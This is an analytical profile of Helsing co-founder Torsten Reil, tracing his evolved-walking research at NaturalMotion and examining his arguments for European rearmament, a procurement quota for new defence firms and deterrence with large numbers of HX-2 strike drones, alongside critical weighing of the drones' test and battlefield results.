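# Torsten Reil's public advocacy for defence technology and European rearmament

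## From game animation to a defence company

Torsten Reil is a technology entrepreneur who has founded two companies. The first, NaturalMotion, made animation software and later mobile games. Zynga, an American games company, bought it in 2014. The second is Helsing, a Munich company that sells artificial intelligence and drones to armed forces. Reil started Helsing in 2021 with Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler, and runs it with Scherf. *Defence AI company Helsing hits $18bn valuation in $1.8bn Series E* (Singsit, 2026) put its value at $18 billion in July 2026.

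Alongside the business, Reil argues in public that Europe must rearm quickly, buy from new European firms and deter Russia with very large numbers of drones. The urgency comes from a forecast of Russian and Chinese invasions. His case centres on the strike drone, or loitering munition, a single-use drone that flies to a target and explodes on it. These drones are meant to provide deterrence by denial, which means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail, rather than by threatening punishment afterwards. The main technical obstacle is jamming, radio interference that cuts a drone's link to its operator or its satellite navigation. Fortune (2025) reported that Russian jamming makes drones on the front in Ukraine veer off course or fall out of the sky.

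### Teaching a simulated body to walk

Reil trained as a biologist. He received a degree from Oxford in 1998 and a master's in evolutionary and adaptive systems from Sussex in 1999, then returned to Oxford for a doctorate in theoretical biology. NaturalMotion's technology grew out of research on how nervous systems control movement. *Evolution of Central Pattern Generators for Bipedal Walking* (Reil and Husbands, 2002) describes an early version in detail.

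Walking on two legs is hard to simulate because a two-legged body falls over unless something keeps correcting it. Animators usually got round this with motion capture, filming a person and transferring the movement to a digital figure. The result looks right, but the method is little help for movements nobody has filmed. Roboticists wrote rules for each phase of a step and tuned them by hand for each gait. Reil and Husbands wanted to evolve a working controller through selection instead of tuning one by hand.

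They began with a body. It had two legs and a link between them, with no feet or ankles, and it stood in a physics simulator that computed forces and contact with the ground. Each hip could swing in two directions and each knee in one, which made six movements to control. Every joint behaved like a damped spring:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − current angle) − damping × (speed of the joint)

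A controller therefore only had to keep changing the six target angles. It didn't have to calculate forces, because the springs pulled the limbs along.

The controller was a network of ten artificial neurons, all connected to one another. Each neuron multiplied the outputs of the others by weights, which nobody chose by hand, and added up the results. Each neuron also had a bias and a time constant that set how quickly it reacted. Because signals travel in loops, this kind of network tends to fall into a rhythm, much like the nerve circuits that drive walking in animals. Six of the neurons set the target angles.

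Selection began with a generation of 50 networks with random values. Each network controlled the body for up to 50 simulated seconds, and its score was the body's final distance from the starting point. The trial ended early if the body's centre of gravity sank too low. The program then deleted the worse half of the networks, replaced them with copies of the better half, and made small random changes, on average one per network. A full run took 120 generations.

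Reil and Husbands did 100 such runs. Ten produced a walker that stayed up for the full 50 seconds, and in further trials these walkers could go on indefinitely. They covered 20.6 metres on average, compared with 7.9 metres for the best walkers from the failed runs. Some walked backwards and some kept their knees locked. When the researchers also rewarded rhythmic activity, the success rate rose to 80 percent, but this saved much less computer time than the increase might suggest, because the failed runs had used little time, with trials ending early when the body fell over.

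The walkers had no sense of balance or of where their limbs were, and they walked on a flat floor. In a second experiment, walkers with two "ears" were rewarded for approaching a sound. They turned the right way, then became unsteady as they got close.

### Tools first, then games

Reil dropped out of his doctorate to build a company on this work, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of an American venture capital firm. NaturalMotion spun out of Oxford in November 2001. Times Higher Education's *Step forward for animation* names Colm Massey and David Raubenheimer as his co-founders, while other accounts name Michael Buckland and Tariq Iqbal. Reil and Husbands thank both Massey and Raubenheimer in their paper.

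The company sold the technique as software. Endorphin gave film studios digital stunt performers. Euphoria ran during play, so a character's fall depended on what had hit it and where, rather than on a stock animation. Grand Theft Auto IV was the first released game to use it. A third product, Morpheme, was more conventional and blended existing animations.

NaturalMotion later released its own games. Backbreaker Football came out for the iPhone in 2009 and reached five million downloads. The company set up a games division in November 2010, and Reil described its App Store plans to Sheffield (2010) in *NaturalMotion Talks Games Initiative, 'Repeatable' App Store Success*. My Horse followed in 2011, and CSR Racing, released in 2012, made more than $12 million in its first month. Both were free to download. Reil told GamesIndustry.biz that the animation tools were still the company's "DNA",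 and criticised rivals for copying whatever already made money. But the tools do not explain the success of My Horse and CSR Racing, which did not use Euphoria. The first mobile game to use it was Clumsy Ninja. Reil presented the game on stage at Apple's iPhone 5 launch in September 2012, and it came out in November 2013, almost a year late.

Zynga bought NaturalMotion for $527 million in January 2014, its biggest purchase at the time, according to PocketGamer.biz's *NaturalMotion's Torsten Reil on an exciting future of new genres*. Reil stayed on, and GamesIndustry.biz's *Putting the Zing Back into Zynga* describes him overseeing two expensive mobile titles, Dawn of Titans and CSR Racing 2. Zynga closed NaturalMotion's Oxford office in October 2017. By January 2019 Reil was no longer CEO, and Pi Capital's *Bringing AI to life* (2019) announced a talk by NaturalMotion's "former CEO" that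 was still about how virtual creatures learned to walk.

### Crimea, Google and the founding of Helsing

Reil dates his interest in defence to 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea a few weeks after the Zynga sale. According to Contrary Research, he was troubled by how little European and other Western governments did about it, and increasingly worried that open societies were falling behind in key technologies. A second prompt came in 2018, when Google employees protested against a contract with the Pentagon. Reil could not understand the protest: "if the best Google engineers are not prepared to work on this, who is?"

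This is Reil's own account of his motives, and Helsing was founded seven years after Russia annexed Crimea. The dates do support one part of the account. Helsing began in March 2021, eleven months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine brought large numbers of investors into defence, so it was not yet easy to raise money in the field.

The other two founders had experience that Reil, a games entrepreneur, lacked. Scherf, a former partner at the consultancy McKinsey, had spent two years as a special adviser in the German defence ministry and helped set up the armed forces' information service. Köhler had worked on AI for healthcare at a research centre in Munich, and thought that the methods for detecting a drone were similar to those for finding cancer in a CT scan. Helsing states its founding premise on its website: "Defence has become a software problem." At first the firm wrote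 software for other companies' hardware. It started work on producing drones in late 2023 and announced the HX-2, a strike drone of its own design, in December 2024.

Many European venture funds refused to invest in defence when Helsing was starting out. The Japan Times (2025) reported that Scherf had to fight hard for early investment. Helsing raised €8.5 million in its seed round, the first outside money a start-up takes. Its prospects changed when Spotify's founder, Daniel Ek, made an investment that fund managers would not, putting in €100 million through his firm Prima Materia. Ek is now Helsing's chairman.

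Reil treats the source of Helsing's funding as part of his argument about sovereignty, by which he means Europe's ability to build, control and set the rules for its own weapons without depending on the United States. At Helsing's first press day, in Munich in July 2025, he said that the founders had raised the seed round from European investors and kept enough of them in later rounds for the company to remain 80 percent EU-owned. Resilience Media's *How Helsing Sees the World* (2025) has the fullest account of that day. NaturalMotion had been sold to another company, and Reil ruled out ever doing the same with Helsing, though a stock market listing remained possible.

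### What carries over from games, and what does not

Simulation is the clearest link between Reil's animation work and Helsing. Helsing's Centaur project trains software to fly a fighter jet in air combat through reinforcement learning, in which a program attempts a task repeatedly and adjusts itself towards whatever earns a reward. The 2002 walkers were produced by breeding and culling instead, but both methods use a simulated body, a network that controls it, a score and a huge number of attempts. At the press day, reporters watched AI-flown jets fight two retired fighter pilots at flight simulators. Stephanie Lingemann, Helsing's head of air domain, then told them that an AI pilot can gather a million hours of flight training in 72 hours. An experienced human pilot retires with about 5,000. Helsing put on a similar dogfight for Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, in September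 2026, and its uncrewed jet again shot down human pilots in simulation, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Helsing-Drohnenjet schlägt im Simulator echte Piloten* (2026).

Helsing's preference for simple hardware and complex software would also be familiar to a maker of mobile games, since developers all work with the same phones and compete on software. Reil and Scherf said at the press day that traditional arms companies build a very complicated aircraft or vehicle and then add software to support it. Helsing instead wants to build simple machines that carry sensors and autonomous software, which provide most of the capability. Its staff showed reporters a drone frame that takes about 45 minutes to assemble, not counting the motors and electronics.

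Reil also argues that a defence company must move quickly, developing products with its investors' money rather than waiting for government research contracts. The Helsing team said venture-funded firms spend 30 to 40 percent on research and development, while the primes, the large established arms companies that lead major government programmes, spend around 3 percent. Those are Helsing's own figures, and a start-up with few sales will nearly always look research-heavy beside a firm with a full order book. Small teams have also survived in parts of Helsing. Its internal incubator, Area 9, was due to have 40 to 50 people and a separate budget within a company of 600.

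Military AI resembles game animation less in the resources it requires. Two researchers with a physics engine were able to evolve a walking figure, but Reil put the cost of building a competitive military AI company in Europe at "a couple of billion", several times what Zynga paid for NaturalMotion. Köhler warned that small European firms, each working on a single problem, would look competitive for a couple of years and then lose to an American company with ten or a thousand times the resources.

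Reil and Husbands themselves recognised a deeper problem, that their simulated walkers might not work on real robots. They wrote that the walkers could in theory be transferred directly, but they expected complications because the physics engine might not be accurate enough, and they left open whether anyone could cross this "reality gap". A search that rewards only the score will exploit a mistake in the simulator as readily as a law of physics. They mentioned adding random noise to the simulation as one remedy, so that a controller cannot rely on its quirks. More training does not solve the problem, because if a simulator gives an enemy radar the wrong range, every hour of training repeats the error.

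A game has no gap between simulation and reality, because the simulation is the product. A character that stumbles can still be fun to watch (Clumsy Ninja depended on this), and if nine runs out of ten fail, only computer time is lost. The program also has a label for every object, whereas a drone has to work out from a camera image whether the thing below is a tank or a tractor. A game's physics stays the same, while Russian jamming keeps changing. Shield AI, an American drone maker, spent eight months in 2024 reworking its V-BAT drone before it passed Ukrainian jamming tests, Fortune reported, and many other American drones have been unable to perform there. Reil's first career is good evidence that he can build a software company and get a great deal out of simulation, but it doesn't show whether Helsing's weapons hit their targets in a war.

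### Where Reil makes the case

Reil makes the case mainly in interviews and talks. On 2 December 2024, as Helsing announced the HX-2, he told BNN Bloomberg (2024) that the company was pitching the drone to Ukraine and other allies, and added, "We don't have a lot of time." Nine days later, the venture capital podcast 20VC released *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder* (2024), a long conversation about Taiwan, Ukraine, Donald Trump's effect on European defence, how governments buy weapons, and Reil's belief that future war will be "contactless". He also argued that Europe's biggest problem is a lack of ambition, and that capital matters less. This is a slightly odd position for Helsing's founder, since many European funds would not invest in the company, although their refusal could itself be seen as a lack of ambition.

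The Munich press day followed in July 2025. Reil has also given interviews to WIRED and the Financial Times, spoken at Founders Forum and the Resilience Conference, appeared at Bloomberg Tech in 2025, and made the same arguments on social media. He sits on the innovation board of the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of ministers, officers and defence officials. Much of this audience is made up of investors, founders and people already interested in defence technology, and listeners can rarely check a figure during a live conversation.

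Reil's colleagues also speak publicly, and their statements are easy to misattribute to him. Scherf said "Deterrence is only credible if you can move fast", the line that framed the press day, and wrote a published piece on why Europe needs to find targets without outside help. Köhler described massed HX-2s along a border as a "counter invasion shield".

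## The warning about Russia and the call to buy new European weapons

Reil's case for rearmament begins with Russia's annexation of Crimea, which he believes showed that a country with territorial ambitions could act without serious consequences. He told 20VC in December 2024 that this had made another attack only a matter of time. He also warned that America may become less able and less willing to protect Europe. He therefore argues that Europe should spend more on defence, spend it faster, and buy weapons that it controls.

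A government could accept the warning about Russia but reject the call to buy new European weapons. It might prefer American missiles, or tanks from an established German manufacturer, to drones from a start-up.

### How soon could Russia attack?

The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 mostly supports Reil's view of Russia. Western governments had threatened severe sanctions but ruled out sending troops, and Russia invaded anyway. It has not openly invaded any member of NATO, whose members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, so the threat of war with the alliance seems to have deterred it so far. This fits Reil's belief in military strength, but it also shows how much deterrence depends on whether the United States would defend its allies.

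Reil told 20VC that when Helsing's founders started the company in March 2021, they expected Russia to invade Ukraine and China to invade Taiwan, and that the first invasion came sooner than they had thought. He said this almost three years after Russia invaded, by which time he could easily have remembered a general worry as a definite prediction. The claim is still plausible, because Russia was massing troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, and people who start a defence company when most European investors avoid the field presumably expect trouble. But China has not invaded Taiwan, and being right about Ukraine doesn't make Reil right about NATO, because Ukraine had no allies bound to fight for it.

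Resilience Media's *Helsing CEO Torsten Reil Urges Europe to Build for Defence Tech Sovereignty* (2025) describes an October 2025 conference discussion in which Reil pointed to recent incursions into the airspace of several countries, including Poland and Estonia. In September, about 20 Russian drones had crossed into Poland, and three Russian fighter jets had spent about twelve minutes over Estonia. Reil said this had "started to sharpen people's minds", and that governments were now speeding up procurement in a way they perhaps had not a year earlier.

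The incursions are good evidence that Russia is willing to test NATO, but weaker evidence that it plans an invasion. Stopping drones over Poland takes radar and cheap interceptors, whereas the HX-2, the drone Helsing is best known for, attacks targets on the ground. Dutch pilots flying American F-35s shot down some of the drones over Poland.

General Carsten Breuer, Germany's chief of defence, told the BBC in mid-2025 that analysts expected Russia to be able to attack NATO by 2029, and he did not rule out an earlier attack. In February 2025, the Danish Defence Intelligence Service estimated that once the fighting in Ukraine stopped or froze, Russia could fight a local war against one neighbour within about six months, a regional war around the Baltic within about two years and, if the United States stayed out, a large war in Europe within about five years. The estimate did not account for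 NATO's rearmament, and the service thought Russia had probably not decided to start such a war.

These are estimates of what Russia could do, and sceptics such as Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel who specialises in arms control, question whether it wants to. Spending figures give them some support. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the military spending of NATO's European members at $454 billion in 2024, about three times its estimate for Russia. That comparison overstates Europe's advantage, because Russian soldiers and shells cost less and Europe divides its money among about 30 armed forces. Still, a country that has spent years fighting for parts of eastern Ukraine would be taking an enormous risk by attacking a richer alliance.

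The disagreement is about how much warning Europe would get. Intentions can change in months, but weapons take years to order and build, so a government that waits for proof of a planned attack will probably buy too late. That is a good reason to start early. The official estimates broadly support Reil's urgency, but they don't show how much governments should spend or which companies they should buy from.

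### A fifth of the equipment budget

Reil told 20VC that, by his own estimate, new defence companies received less than 1 percent of spending on defence equipment, and he proposed a mandatory share of 20 percent.

In Germany the difference would be several billion euros a year. *How Germany is rearming* (Zinn, 2026) puts the country's defence spending at around €108 billion in 2026, but much of that pays for salaries, buildings and other things besides equipment. According to Contrary Research, 32 percent of European military spending goes on procurement and research. If the same is true of Germany, its equipment budget is about €35 billion. Reil's 20 percent would then be €7 billion a year, compared with less than €350 million at his 1 percent. Germany plans to spend €152 billion on defence in 2029, which would bring the reserved share close to €10 billion. These figures are rough, and Germany's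 true equipment share may well be higher while it restocks.

Germany has since begun to buy from new companies. In February 2026 parliament's budget committee approved strike drone contracts worth €536 million in total with Helsing and Stark Defence, a Berlin start-up, according to AFP's *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026). That is about 1.5 percent of €35 billion, so this one decision passes Reil's 1 percent on paper if all the money falls in a single year, but it is still far below 20 percent.

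Reil attributes the low share mostly to officials' concern for their careers. An official who buys from a prime with decades of contracts is unlikely to lose their job if the product disappoints, but choosing a start-up that then fails is much harder to defend. Procurement rules can also get in the way, since some governments struggle to buy a drone that they will use only once. Reil accepts that many of the rules exist for good reasons and that some officials do want to innovate. A quota would help those officials because they would no longer have to justify buying from a new company.

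Others describe similar obstacles. A source told The Jerusalem Post that long backlogs of orders for conventional equipment give prime contractors less incentive to focus on innovation. *A Zeitenwende for German Defence Finance?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a persistent "valley of death" for companies developing new military technology, the period between early funding and orders large enough to sustain them. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a managing director at the venture capital firm General Catalyst, said in the October 2025 discussion that Sweden had already reserved part of its budget for modern defence technology and that Greece was considering it.

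There is a serious case for the primes, though. They have built submarines, air defence systems and fighter jets, and they can supply spare parts for decades. They have factories, security-cleared staff and enough money to survive a contract that goes wrong. When a start-up promises 10,000 drones, a ministry has little past performance to judge it by. Reil himself expects primes to keep a role, and Helsing often works with them. It supplies AI software for an electronic warfare system that the Swedish prime Saab is providing for the Eurofighter jet. Chomsky, in *Helsing secures major contract to deliver AI for Eurofighter’s next-generation EW capabilities*, describes that contract as worth a nine-figure sum in euros. Saab also owns shares in Helsing.

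A quota would also reward companies for being new, whether or not their products were good. Reil told 20VC that few defence start-ups had reached any scale, so €7 billion a year would at first have to go to a few firms, and Helsing would be among the first to benefit. It isn't clear how long a company worth $18 billion should count as new, or what would stop an established prime contractor from setting up a subsidiary to qualify.

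Germany's strike drone purchase is a more cautious way of bringing in new suppliers. Parliament allows the armed forces to buy drones in series only after they pass qualification, and firm orders so far cover only the drones needed for that testing, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). Stark's Virtus completed its live-warhead trials at the end of August 2026, and Helsing's HX-2 followed in mid-November. The drone from Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms company, will be tested later because Germany bought it later. Nine months after the committee's vote, Helsing still had no series order. The testing requirement protects the armed forces from buying thousands of drones that don't work and makes the start-ups and Rheinmetall pass the same kind of test, though Reil could call the process slow.

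### Weapons that Europe controls

At the October 2025 conference, Reil argued that Europe should develop "homegrown systems that we control", including how much autonomy those systems have. His example was the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat jet that he said Europe could and should build itself. Helsing had shown a full-size design study of the jet in September 2025 at Grob Aircraft, a Bavarian manufacturer it owns, and expected the production version to be operational within four years. Großwald gives target dates of early 2027 for the first flight and around 2029 for entry into service.

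The practical argument for sovereignty is that a supplier can withhold spare parts, software updates or permission to export. If Europe is rearming partly because it may not be able to rely on the United States, it makes little sense to rely on American weapons. But buying from a European company does not guarantee control, because a German company that keeps its code secret can also leave the German government dependent on it. Helsing has partly addressed this problem. Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company gave the German procurement office the source code for the first release of MissionOSBw, state-owned mission software for uncrewed combat aircraft. With the code, Germany could in principle inspect the software and have another firm change it.

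Zu Fürstenberg supported sovereignty on stage, but said there were technologies that Europeans "just don't have" and that it made sense to work with the Americans on the Patriot air defence system and the F-35. The Patriot example is debatable, since France and Italy make their own system, SAMP/T, which Denmark chose over Patriot in 2025. The F-35 is a better example because no European company makes a comparable stealth fighter. The CA-1 Europa, which has not yet flown, is a different kind of aircraft. Zu Fürstenberg also said that Europe must resolve its dependence on China, which includes parts for drones designed in Europe, if it wants to make drones in large numbers.

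Reil's demands for speed and for sovereignty conflict where Europe has no product of its own. If Breuer's date of 2029 is right, the CA-1 Europa would arrive, on Helsing's schedule, at about the same time as the danger. A government that wants more combat power before then has to buy something that already exists, which will sometimes be American. The conflict is much smaller for strike drones, which several European firms already make, so Reil's argument is stronger for drones than for jets.

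European governments also disagree among themselves. The Future Combat Air System, a Franco-German project to build a fighter jet, collapsed in June 2026 after a long feud between Airbus and France's Dassault over who would lead the work. Germany went ahead alone with the software meant to link its aircraft, drones and sensors, and was preparing a €580 million contract for Helsing, according to documents seen by Politico and reported in *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract* (Stan, 2026). Reil speaks of European sovereignty, but Germany would control this software, which may not reassure a Polish or French general much more than American control would.

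### What Helsing stands to gain

Helsing would profit from almost everything Reil recommends, including larger budgets, a quota for new companies and a preference for European suppliers. It also needs the business more than a traditional contractor might. INDUSTRIEMAGAZIN's *3,4 Milliarden Euro gegen die alte Rüstungsindustrie* describes how Helsing builds weapons ahead of government orders, which means its investors lose their money if the orders don't come.

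Those investors put in another $1.8 billion in July 2026, at a valuation of $18 billion. Helsing (2026) named General Catalyst among them and listed zu Fürstenberg as a member of its board. General Catalyst had also led an earlier round of €450 million. So when Reil and zu Fürstenberg agreed on stage that Europe should buy from companies like Helsing, a founder was agreeing with one of his backers. Zu Fürstenberg also said that Europe was "outpacing the US in total defence spend". She may have meant the rate of growth, since the United States spent more than twice as much in 2024 as all of NATO's European members together.

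The July round also raised doubts about how European Helsing is. The Next Web's *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation* points out that the company markets itself on sovereignty while taking money from JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and a Canadian pension fund. Reil had said in May that Helsing was still about 80 percent European-owned, before the planned round grew from $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion. The valuation includes the new money, so investors in the round bought about a tenth of the company. If Helsing was 80 percent European-owned before the round, the European stake would have fallen only to about 72 percent even if every new share went to non-Europeans. That supports Helsing's description of itself as "predominantly European-owned", although foreign investors can have influence without a majority.

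Some critics object to the influence of companies like Helsing on more than commercial grounds. Ahead of the February 2026 vote, IMI, an antimilitarist research group in Tübingen, complained that there was hardly any political debate left about buying attack drones, which it considered an epochal break. The public was arguing about whether the drones worked. AFP's account partly supports this complaint. It describes criticism of the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark, and says Germany's old objections to armed drones have largely faded because of the threat from Russia. Some start-ups also advise the German government, according to The Jerusalem Post, so they can help define the need they hope to fill. However, a parliamentary committee did limit the money they could receive, capping orders at €1 billion for each company. IMI put the planned contracts at €4.3 billion in total.

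At a Bloomberg conference in London in October 2025, Reil said that his industry was in a bubble and that some investors would lose money. Of Europe's defence start-ups, he said, "80% of these companies probably won't make it", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Helsing Co-CEO Reil Warns of Defense Tech Bubble in Europe* (2025). The warning suggests that he does more than promote the sector, but it does Helsing little harm, since he also predicted consolidation, which usually suits the largest company. An investor who believed him would have good reason to choose Helsing over a smaller rival.

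The prediction also makes the 20 percent quota look riskier. If Reil is right, a government that spread €7 billion a year among new companies would be relying on many suppliers that would soon disappear. Losing a supplier would be a serious problem for a fighter jet that has to fly for 30 years, but less so for a drone that explodes on its first mission. Drones in storage would still need new software as Russian jamming changes.

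Reil may be right despite his conflict of interest, and trying to sell to defence ministries will have taught him things about procurement that an outsider does not know. The conflict matters most where his own word is the main evidence. The Danish intelligence service, which has no commercial interest in drones, reached its view of Russia independently. But the estimate that new companies get less than 1 percent has no comparable support, and neither does the proposed quota of 20 percent. A ministry could check the estimate against its own contracts before adopting any quota.

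## The case for deterring Russia with large numbers of drones

Reil's argument for deterring Russia with strike drones begins with how Helsing builds a drone and ends with what a Russian general would expect. Some of its steps have much better support than others.

### From a simple drone to a failed invasion

Helsing prefers simple hardware and complex software, which makes a drone cheaper and easier to build in large numbers. Reil told 20VC that the company had looked for a Western manufacturer able to work on that scale but found mostly firms building small numbers of expensive drones, so it designed the HX-2 itself. The HX-2 weighs 12 kg and, by Helsing's account, flies up to 100 km. Reil calls the goal "precise mass", meaning weapons that are accurate yet cheap enough to build and use in large numbers.

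Large numbers of drones can overwhelm an air defence because it can only stop so many weapons at once. If a battery has 16 missiles ready and every one hits, 34 of 50 drones arriving together still get through. At €17,500 each, a recent price for the HX-2, all 50 drones cost far less than a single Patriot missile. Reil told 20VC that this tactic, called saturation, could solve almost every problem. It also works against Europe. *Helsing unveils interceptor missiles designed to chase Russia's fast-flying Geran drones* (Sprenger, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Helsing began offering missiles to shoot down Russia's fast Geran attack drones for under $100,000 a shot. At close to $100,000, one shot would still cost several times as much as an HX-2.

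Saturation works much less well against jamming than against interceptor missiles, because a missile stops one drone, while a jammer can affect every drone in range and isn't used up. Reil said that in Ukraine there were jamming stations every few kilometres along the front. The drone therefore needs a camera and software that can navigate without satellites, recognise a target and steer the last stretch after the radio link is lost. This final steering, called terminal guidance, works only on a target that an operator has already approved. Reil told 20VC that Helsing would have started working on jamming sooner if its founders had known how soon the war would come.

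If all this works, an invading Russian force would suffer heavy losses before it got far. This deters an invasion only if Russian commanders believe it beforehand. They can watch how Helsing's drones perform in Ukraine, so a bad record there weakens the deterrent even if Helsing later fixes the faults.

### How many drones?

In December 2024 Reil told 20VC that deterrence might take thousands or tens of thousands of strike drones. On 18 February 2025 he posted that 100,000 HX-2s "would deter a land invasion of Europe once and for all", and that Helsing was ready to make them. Wccftech (2025) reproduced the post along with a reply from an X user who scoffed at the idea that "100K 12kg drones will do it". Helsing has since estimated that Germany alone would need 200,000 drones for two months of war.

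These numbers measure different things. Reil's December figure was for strike drones in general, while his February figure was for a stock of one model for all of Europe. Helsing's 200,000 is the number one country would use in two months of fighting. At that rate, Germany alone would use up Europe's 100,000 in a month. The stock could still deter Russia if its generals expected to lose within that month, but "once and for all" is too strong, because they could also plan to keep fighting after the drones ran out.

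A rough calculation suggests that 100,000 drones is at least a sensible number for stopping a first assault. NATO's land border with Russia is about 2,500 km long, so an even spread would put 40 drones on each kilometre. With a range of 100 km, about 8,000 drones could reach the point of attack from either side along the border. Helsing claims a 70 percent success rate for its missions in Ukraine, which would mean 5,600 hits. A critical Ukrainian document gives a rate of 36 percent, which would mean about 2,900. Either number would badly damage the leading brigades of an invasion, although a warhead of a few kilograms won't always destroy a tank. The calculation leaves out Belarus and assumes that every drone is at the border with a crew ready to launch it.

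Helsing thinks Germany would need 100,000 drones a month in wartime, a rate Ukraine may already have exceeded with a simpler type of drone. Reil cited reports that Ukraine was building 1.5 million FPV drones a year, or 125,000 a month. These are small craft that a pilot flies through a video link. They fly much shorter distances than the drones Helsing has in mind and can cost as little as $500 before labour, according to *Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe* (Matlack, Schwartz and Gill, 2025).

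### What 100,000 would cost

An earlier German plan to buy 12,000 strike drones for €300 million implied a price of €25,000 each, or €2.5 billion for 100,000. Newer figures are both lower and higher. The New York Times visited Helsing's factory in July 2026, and a summary of the visit by the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, *Секретний завод у Німеччині випускає ударні дрони зі штучним інтелектом для України* (2026), gives a price of about €17,500. According to Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*, Helsing's part of the German order of February 2026 came to about €270 million for 4,300 HX-2s, or nearly €63,000 each.

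| Basis for the price | Each | 100,000 drones | 200,000 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory visit, July 2026 | €17,500 | €1.75 billion | €3.5 billion |
| Earlier German plan | €25,000 | €2.5 billion | €5 billion |
| German order, February 2026 | about €63,000 | €6.3 billion | €12.6 billion |

The German order includes training equipment, supporting systems and documentation as well as drones, according to Army Recognition's *Germany Approves €540M Medium-Range Loitering Munition Procurement* (2026). An army new to the HX-2 needs these too, so the higher price is a better guide to a first purchase, though a much larger order would spread the extra costs over more drones.

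Europe could afford any of these totals for 100,000 drones. Even €6.3 billion is less than 6 percent of Germany's defence spending for 2026. But Germany is planning to buy far fewer. Parliament capped Helsing's orders at €1 billion, which would buy about 16,000 HX-2s at the February price.

Production is a bigger obstacle than money. A factory making 1,000 drones a month would need more than eight years to make 100,000. Finishing by the end of 2029 would take about three such factories, all running at full rate from now. Helsing's known output is lower. Helsing (2026) said in January that it was delivering several hundred drones a month to Ukraine, which uses them, so they don't add to a European stockpile. More factories seem feasible, since the one the New York Times visited had only about 100 workers, many from the car industry, and Helsing says it could move the plant within a day. In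 July the company also announced a factory in West Virginia, according to sUAS News' *Helsing Expands U.S. Market* (2026). That would add capacity, but making drones in America fits poorly with Reil's call for European sovereignty.

### The HF-1 and the HX-2 in Ukraine

Helsing has supplied Ukraine with two strike drones. The first was the HF-1, made with a Ukrainian manufacturer and supplied under a 2024 deal for 4,000 drones. Odessa Journal's *Helsing boosts Ukraine’s defense with delivery of 1,950 AI loitering munitions* reported that Helsing's Simon Brünjes said at the Munich press day that the company had delivered 1,950 of them by July 2025.

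In January 2026 Bloomberg described a German defence ministry presentation from the previous November. According to the Kyiv Post, the presentation listed about 40 percent of the delivered HF-1s as still in Ukraine's inventory. Critics in Ukraine thought the drone too expensive and ineffective, and the parties were converting the rest of the contract to the HX-2. Helsing answered that the contract had provided for the switch from the start. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why Ukraine had left so many HF-1s unused during a war. Germany still included 600 HF-1s in a January aid package, as Kutielieva and Balachuk (2026) noted in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*.

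According to the presentation, only 25 percent of the HX-2 drones also launched in frontline tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical faults in the catapult, according to Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate*. Both Helsing models also lacked the components for three promised AI functions: guidance on the way to the target, visual target acquisition and terminal guidance. Three sources said that jamming near the front cut the drones' links with their operators.

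The missing AI functions matter more to Reil's argument than the catapult, which engineers can repair. Helsing relies on onboard guidance to counter jamming, and without that guidance an HX-2 that loses its link has no obvious advantage over a cheaper drone.

The German newspaper WELT then reported on a Ukrainian document sent to the German defence ministry, which said the HX-2 had hit its target in five of 14 cases. Militarnyi lists unstable video, limited target acquisition and a rigid touch control that forced operators into risky manoeuvres, and says most of the causes were unrelated to Russian air defences. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* instead blames Russian jamming. The two accounts may be compatible, since jamming can make video unstable without air defences firing.

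Fourteen attempts are too few to establish a hit rate precisely. Five hits is 36 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 16 to 61 percent. A drone that really hit half the time would score five or fewer hits in about one in five sets of 14 attempts. The interval also assumes independent attempts, so the real uncertainty is larger if the same crew flew them all against the same jammer. The result does make a hit rate near 100 percent very unlikely under those conditions.

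Helsing rejected the launch failure claim and said it did not know of the presentation. It called the documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging". It said the unit that tested the HX-2 had asked for more than 1,000 additional drones, and that more than six Ukrainian units wanted it. The company also reported hit rates at or very near 100 percent in military tests in Germany, the United Kingdom and Kenya, according to Chomsky's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims*. A spokeswoman for the German ministry said its management had not reviewed or approved the presentation, and Ukraine declined to comment on classified information.

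The ministry's statement makes the presentation less authoritative, but the ministry did not say the figures were wrong. The near-perfect tests don't contradict the Ukrainian results, because they took place in Kenya, without Russian jamming. The request for 1,000 more drones is better evidence for Helsing, since the unit that made it had seen the faults itself. But it was not an order, and Germany pays for the drones, so the unit did not have to weigh the HX-2 against cheaper alternatives.

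### Results since February 2026

The HX-2's reported results have improved a great deal since then. American and British soldiers tried it under electronic warfare conditions in Lithuania in April and May 2026 and hit 15 of 17 targets, according to razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. The 95 percent interval for that result is about 66 to 97 percent, entirely above the interval for the 14 Ukrainian attempts, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The drone had probably improved, and the exercise was probably also easier than the war.

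In July, 24 Канал reported Helsing's claim that about 70 percent of HX-2 combat missions in Ukraine succeed. At that rate, a result as poor as the five in 14 in the tests WELT described would occur less than 1 percent of the time. So either the HX-2 has improved since those tests or Helsing counts differently, perhaps by leaving out failed launches. Soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade put the rate at about 80 percent in a video by the state-owned outlet UNITED24 Media, summarised in DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*, but a promotional video is weak evidence for a percentage.

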